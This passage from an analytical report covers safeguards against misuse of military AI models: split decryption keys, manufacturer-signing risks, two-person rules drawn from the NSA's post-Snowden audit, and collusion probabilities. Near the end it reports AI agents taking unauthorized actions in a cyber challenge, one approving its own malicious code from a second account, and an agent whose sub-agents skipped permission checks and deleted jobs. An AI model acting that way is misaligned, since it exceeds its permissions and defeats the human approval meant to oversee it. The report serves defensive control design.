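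Moving the service onto the model owner's machine removes the cloud company's access, but if the ministry is the owner, its administrators still have access. People outside the ministry's chain of command therefore need to hold some of the shares. Suppose two officials, a judge, a parliamentary inspector and an employee of the vendor each hold one share, and the quorum is three. The two officials then cannot start a second deployment without persuading or deceiving at least one outsider.

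This gives outsiders some of the power over military systems that Hegseth objected to in Anthropic's case. Their power is more limited, because holders who withhold their shares can prevent a model from starting but cannot interrupt one already running. The parties could also agree to have the program erase the weights unless the holders renew their approval every week. Outsiders could then end an unlawful operation, though perhaps too late, but a dispute or a lost connection could also disable a lawful one.

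An outside holder also has to be able to refuse to hand over a share. A president who can dismiss the judge or replace the inspector may be able to collect three shares without breaking any encryption. Holders in another country would be harder to pressure, but few governments would let foreigners decide whether a military system can restart.

### When the government can order the manufacturer to sign

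Every approver ultimately relies on the manufacturer's signature. NVIDIA signs the firmware its accelerators run and operates online services that check the chips' statements, supply the expected fingerprints and report whether certificates are still valid. A government that could compel NVIDIA might obtain signed firmware that leaks the weights, or a false confirmation that an unprotected machine is protected. The key service would accept either because the signature would be genuine.

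There is no public evidence that a government has done this to an AI accelerator. But Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without restrictions, so an order to a supplier is plausible. It is unsettled whether that law could force a company to sign something false.

Requiring signatures from two manufacturers helps less than it seems to. A typical machine has a protected processor from Intel or AMD and accelerators from NVIDIA, and each produces its own signed statement. But the accelerator has to hold readable weights to run the model, so if its firmware leaks them, an accurate statement from the processor does not protect them.

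A better precaution is for the key holders to accept only specific firmware versions that independent experts have examined, even if the manufacturer has signed others. They can also list the individual chips they trust, which would exclude a newly certified fake. Neither measure helps if the manufacturer can forge a statement for a chip already on the list, or if the examined version contains a hidden weakness. The faction would also need the manufacturer's employees to cooperate. They might refuse the order or report it, but this safeguard depends on their courage rather than on encryption.

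### Which adversaries does this stop?

| Adversary | Effect of the design |
| --- | --- |
| Outsider who steals the encrypted file | Stopped, unless the key leaks or the encryption fails later |
| Administrator of the storage, backups or host machine | Stopped while the hardware protection holds and no plain copy exists |
| Administrator who alone can edit the key policy | Not stopped, unless the key is divided |
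| Intruder sending plain weights over a limited connection | Slowed, and stopped if someone notices in time |
| Faction that owns the building and has hardware specialists | Slowed |
| Leader who can direct enough key holders or the manufacturer | Slowed if people resist, otherwise not stopped |
| Anyone who already has plain weights | Unaffected |

The design protects best against a lone administrator, who was the easiest way around a gate in most of the earlier examples. It does much less against a leader with authority over the site, the key holders and the supplier. Even then, the leader has to involve people who would not otherwise have known about the second copy.

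Encryption does nothing about weights that somebody has already released unencrypted. Encrypting the original leaves earlier copies unchanged, and withdrawing the key has no effect on a copy that never needed one. The accelerators don't stop these copies from running either, because they also run unencrypted models when the owner leaves confidential mode off.

Unencrypted copies can come from several places besides public downloads, including training, which normally produces one before anyone encrypts the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying that copy immediately after encryption or carrying out the final training inside a protected area. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight protected accelerators, so the second option is practical at that scale. If a ministry trains its own version on secret material without either precaution,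 its engineers will have an unencrypted copy of the most sensitive model.

A government therefore has to require encryption before the first delivery. A contractor that received unencrypted weights last year may still have a copy, even if it certifies that it deleted them. The government can still encrypt the next model from the start and give only that model access to new data and weapons.

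## How can administrators be prevented from acting alone?

Dividing a decryption key among several officials stops a lone administrator from starting a second copy of a model. The administrator may still be able to change the approval rule on a deployment that is already running, or delete its logs afterwards. The usual remedy is two-person integrity, which requires a second authorized person whenever anyone performs a sensitive action or has access to sensitive material.

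### Where the two-person rule comes from

The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires a partner who can recognise a mistake. Armed forces also apply the rule to cryptographic keys, which spies can copy, as they can model weights. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold encryption secrets to the Soviet Union until the FBI arrested him in 1985. Under American rules for top-secret keys, two people hold separate combinations to the safe, so neither can open it alone.

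In June 2013, after Snowden's disclosures, NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators had access similar to Snowden's to parts of the agency's networks. Most of them were contractors, according to The Washington Times (2013). The next month he announced a "two-man rule" requiring two administrators to work together to reach key information, as Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) reported. The agency also locked its server rooms and required a team of two to enter them. The Schneier on Security blog post *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* quotes a report that Alexander expected the change to take time because the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix.

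### What the inspector general found at the NSA

The NSA began 40 security measures in June 2013 and told the congressional intelligence committees two years later that it had completed 34. Congress then asked the Defense Department's inspector general to check. The inspector general published the results in August 2016 in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*. The government released a redacted version in June 2017 after a freedom-of-information request, according to Government Executive (2017).

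The auditors chose seven measures that concerned privileged access and visited four sites.

| Measure | Auditors' verdict |
| --- | --- |
| New model for system administration | Effective |
| Count of all administrators | Effective |
| Two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly in place |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
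| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

The Department of Defense Inspector General found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside the guarded rooms at three of the four sites. Requiring two people to enter a room together is less effective if one of them can open a rack while the other is busy.

The agency did not know how many people had held privileged access before the reform, because it no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them. It withdrew the rights from a group of users and made them reapply, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily. Officials sometimes declared a measure complete before writing the internal report on it.

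The NSA called its progress "a good news story". It argued that it had acted quickly in an emergency and that no plan can eliminate the risk from insiders. The inspector general agreed that the agency had reduced some of the risk. The audit is ten years old, and redactions hide much of how the two-person rule worked in practice, so it is weak evidence about the NSA today. But the agency had just suffered an enormous leak and had strong reasons to succeed, and its overseers would still have been misled if they had relied on its own count of completed measures. Overseers of an AI system should send inspectors to test whether its controls work.

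### What an administrator would experience

Privileged access management tools limit and record what administrators do. In a ministry that used all the common ones, an engineer would have no administrator rights by default. To repair a failed disk, she would request access to one machine, give a reason and confirm her identity with a physical security key. A second administrator would then approve or refuse the request. If he approved it, she would receive rights to that machine for perhaps an hour, after which they would lapse even if she had forgotten to log out. She would connect through a gateway that recorded the session, and the recording and logs would go immediately to a separate system on which neither of them had an account.

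If nobody was available to approve an urgent repair, an administrator could use an emergency account. This would alert an inspector outside the ministry, who could watch the session and cut it off.

SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes four controls that limit administrators' power. AC-6 concerns least privilege, the principle that people should have only the access their work requires. The other three require dual authorization, NIST's term for approval by two people: AC-3(2) for privileged commands (G5 Cybersecurity, *NIST SP 800-53*), CM-5(4) for changes to a system (Cloudaware, *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change*), and AU-9(5) for moving or deleting audit records (myctrl.tools, *AU-9(5) Dual Authorization*).

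Each organisation chooses which commands, components and records the last three controls cover, so an agency could comply with AC-3(2) by listing only a command that nobody uses. NIST's standard baselines leave out all three controls, even for high-impact systems, so an agency has to decide to adopt them. A stricter standard for contractors, SP 800-172, requires two people for critical or sensitive operations that affect controlled unclassified information, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e*. That requirement would cover model weights only if the government treated them as controlled unclassified information.

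Approving an hour of access is also a weaker safeguard than approving a command, because the engineer can use her rights for things she did not mention in the request. For the most dangerous actions, she should submit the exact script for the second administrator to approve, and the system would run only that script. He has to be able to understand it, or he is in the same position as Microsoft's digital escorts.

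A similar process can control a vendor's support staff. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval let a customer approve or refuse a support engineer's request to access its data. Anthropic said in 2025 that partners running its models must have "access approval controls". Customer approval protects a ministry from a disloyal vendor engineer, but does little if the ministry's own leaders invited the engineer in. To guard against that, someone outside the ministry would also have to approve the session.

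### Anthropic's rule for model weights

In May 2025, Anthropic described a two-party rule for access to its model weights. An employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said that holders of privileged cloud accounts must also log in again every hour, and that its systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. Its August 2026 report still listed two-party approval, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog rud.is.

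Outsiders cannot tell how many exceptions Anthropic's two-party control rule has. In February Anthropic redacted part of its description of the rule. In August it listed ten controls and redacted caveats on six, without identifying which six. It is reasonable to redact details that would help a thief, but a government buying the model would need to see them.

Anthropic's security standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom the company defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These people most need a second approver. Requiring one makes it harder for an insider, or a hacker using an insider's account, to reach the weights alone, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop a determined insider.

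In August 2026, OpenAI announced measures for its Astra model that included isolated test environments and encryption of the weights, according to Techzine. These measures limit what software and AI agents can reach, but do not by themselves require a second person to approve an administrator's actions.

### Twenty administrators and one leader

Two conspirators can defeat a two-person rule, as The Daily Dot pointed out in 2013. Its value therefore depends on how likely an organisation is to employ two people who would abuse their access. Suppose it has *n* administrators, each with an independent chance *p* of being willing. If *X* is the number who are willing, the chances of at least one and at least two are

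$$P(X\ge 1)=1-(1-p)^n$$

$$P(X\ge 2)=1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}$$

If each of 20 administrators independently has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to bypass approval, the chance that at least one is willing is about 18 per cent, and the chance that at least two are willing is about 1.7 per cent. Nobody has measured the real chance, so the 1 per cent is only an illustration.

| Administrators | At least one willing | At least two willing |
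| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Requiring a second administrator's approval gives much less protection in a large organisation if any administrator can approve any other's request. Among 1,000 administrators, about as many as the NSA had in 2013, there would almost certainly be two willing to collude. They would still have to find each other, and would risk being reported each time they approached a colleague. Even so, a ministry should keep the group who can approve each other's requests small.

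NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the approval duty to make collusion harder. If only two of 20 administrators are willing to collude, and software picks the approver at random from the 19 who didn't make the request, a request from one has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching the other. Over ten attempts the chance rises to about 42 per cent, so honest approvers must report suspicious requests as well as refuse them. The software should also hide the approver's name until the request is final. Otherwise, one conspirator could make ordinary requests until the software picked the other, then change the request before it was approved.

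These calculations fail if one leader appoints both people and can dismiss them. Let *c* be the chance that this leader wants the abuse and can make the administrators comply. The chance that two people will cooperate becomes

$$P = c+(1-c)\,P(X\ge 2)$$

If *c* is 5 per cent, the chance for 20 administrators is about 6.6 per cent instead of 1.7. Requiring a third administrator to agree lowers it only to about 5.1 per cent. Requiring more subordinates to agree cannot lower it below 5 per cent, because the leader can direct them all.

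A company also has to prevent its chief executive from acting alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends restricting insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations alone.

### Approvers the leader cannot replace

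An approver whom the leader does not control lowers the risk much more than another subordinate would. If that approver would go along with the leader in one case out of ten, the risk from the leader's route falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But it is hard to find someone who is independent and also understands the request.

| Second approver | Who can remove the approver | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
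| Colleague in the same office | The same leader | Takes the same orders |
| Administrator in another ministry | Another minister | Head of government may control both |
| Vendor's employee | The vendor | Vendor may fear losing the contract |
| Inspector general | In the United States, the president | President can choose a replacement |
| Judge with tenure | Usually nobody in the executive | May be slow and unable to read the command |
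| Legislature's auditor | The legislature | May lack the legal power to approve |

In the United States, a law requiring the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to consent before the military starts an AI deployment might be unconstitutional. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give executive powers to the head of GAO, because Congress can remove him. Giving GAO notice and a right to inspect would be legally safer but weaker.

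Judges already authorize searches and surveillance, so asking one to approve a new AI deployment would build on an existing practice. A judge could understand a request to start a second copy of a model at a named site for a stated purpose, but would need an independent engineer, who should work for the court, to confirm that the technical change does what the ministry claims.

### Five actions that need a second person

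Aerospace Corporation's *AU-9(5)*, a page of security guidance for spacecraft, includes a requirement for commands with "unrecoverable consequence". A government could similarly require a second person's approval for actions that would create a way to use an AI system without approval or permanently remove evidence.

| Action | What the second person should check |
| --- | --- |
| Exporting weights | Destination, encryption and entry in the register of copies |
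| Starting a deployment | Presence of the gate, its settings and notice to overseers |
| Changing the gate | Exact change to the quorum, approvers, code or credentials |
| Editing or deleting logs | Legal basis, and whether an outside copy exists |
| Opening vendor access | Named engineer, task, permissions and end time |

Each entry has to include actions that achieve the same result under another name. For example, restoring a backup on a different machine counts as an export, and creating an approver's account counts as a change to the approval gate.

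Turning off logging should require the same safeguards as editing the logs. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the company from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later examined the conversations it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse. In a government system, a similar setting could hide months of improper requests, so changing it should require two people and alert someone outside.

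Any authorized administrator should be able to take most protective actions alone, such as stopping an export, closing a vendor's session or shutting down a suspicious deployment. One disloyal administrator could then interrupt a lawful operation, which might be dangerous in combat. A ministry could reduce that risk by keeping a standby deployment that the same administrator does not control.

### The cost in staff and speed

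A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person available at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. A ministry that needed a requester and an approver around the clock would employ about ten people, and also requiring an approver in another institution would add five. A large armed force could easily afford this, but a small agency might have to share approvers with other agencies.

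Approvals need not take long. If the five actions came up a combined 12 times a week and each review took ten minutes, the approver would spend two hours a week on them. Reviewing every routine command would take far longer and could make the reviews worse. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that employees' checks on commands from its coding AI seemed weak against even simple disguises. Reviewers almost never saw anything malicious and had probably become less careful. A ministry could occasionally send its approvers a harmful test request that the system would never carry out, and see who approved it.

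Leaders will also want to relax controls that slow important work. OpenAI said in August 2026 that meeting stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Those standards required isolating AI workloads, not getting a second person's approval, but a ministry could face similar pressure if an operation were delayed while waiting for a second approver.

NIST's guidance on audit records, as myctrl.tools reproduces it, does not require two people to approve an action when an immediate response is necessary for public or environmental safety. This exception makes sense for restarting a system that people depend on, but it is hard to think of an emergency in which deleting a log would protect anyone's safety.

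If one person can use an emergency route, everything it permits effectively needs only that person's approval. The route could therefore let an administrator restart a registered deployment with its approval gate unchanged, but never export model weights or erase records. A faction could still declare a false emergency, so the outsider who receives the alert needs the power to end a session in progress.

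### When an AI agent is the administrator

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA considered automating more of its administrators' work, according to Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions*. That would leave fewer people able to steal files. AI agents can now do much more of this work, but if the agent that requests an action and the agent that approves it both obey the same official, that official can still act alone.

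An agent may also give the second approval itself. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access and without some of their normal safeguards. In ten runs, agents took unauthorized action against real targets. In the most serious case, an agent submitted a software change containing hidden malicious code and approved it from another account it controlled. An approval check that only requires two different accounts would have accepted this change. Each approval should require a person's physical token, which no agent should be able to use.

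Limits on an agent must also apply to any agents it starts. rud.is reports that an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of machines. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletions. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the bypass.

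AI could still be useful as an extra reviewer. In an early test, Anthropic's AI supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated trajectories containing subtle attacks. Such a reviewer could warn a human approver about a harmful line in a long script that a bored person might miss. But the attacks were artificial, and a supervisor built on the same model as the agent might share its faults. The AI reviewer should advise the two people but not replace either of them.

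Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by humans and other AI systems. A ministry could monitor its administrators in the same way. Anyone able to instruct the monitoring system could tell it to ignore certain people, so changing its instructions should require approval from a second person outside the ministry.
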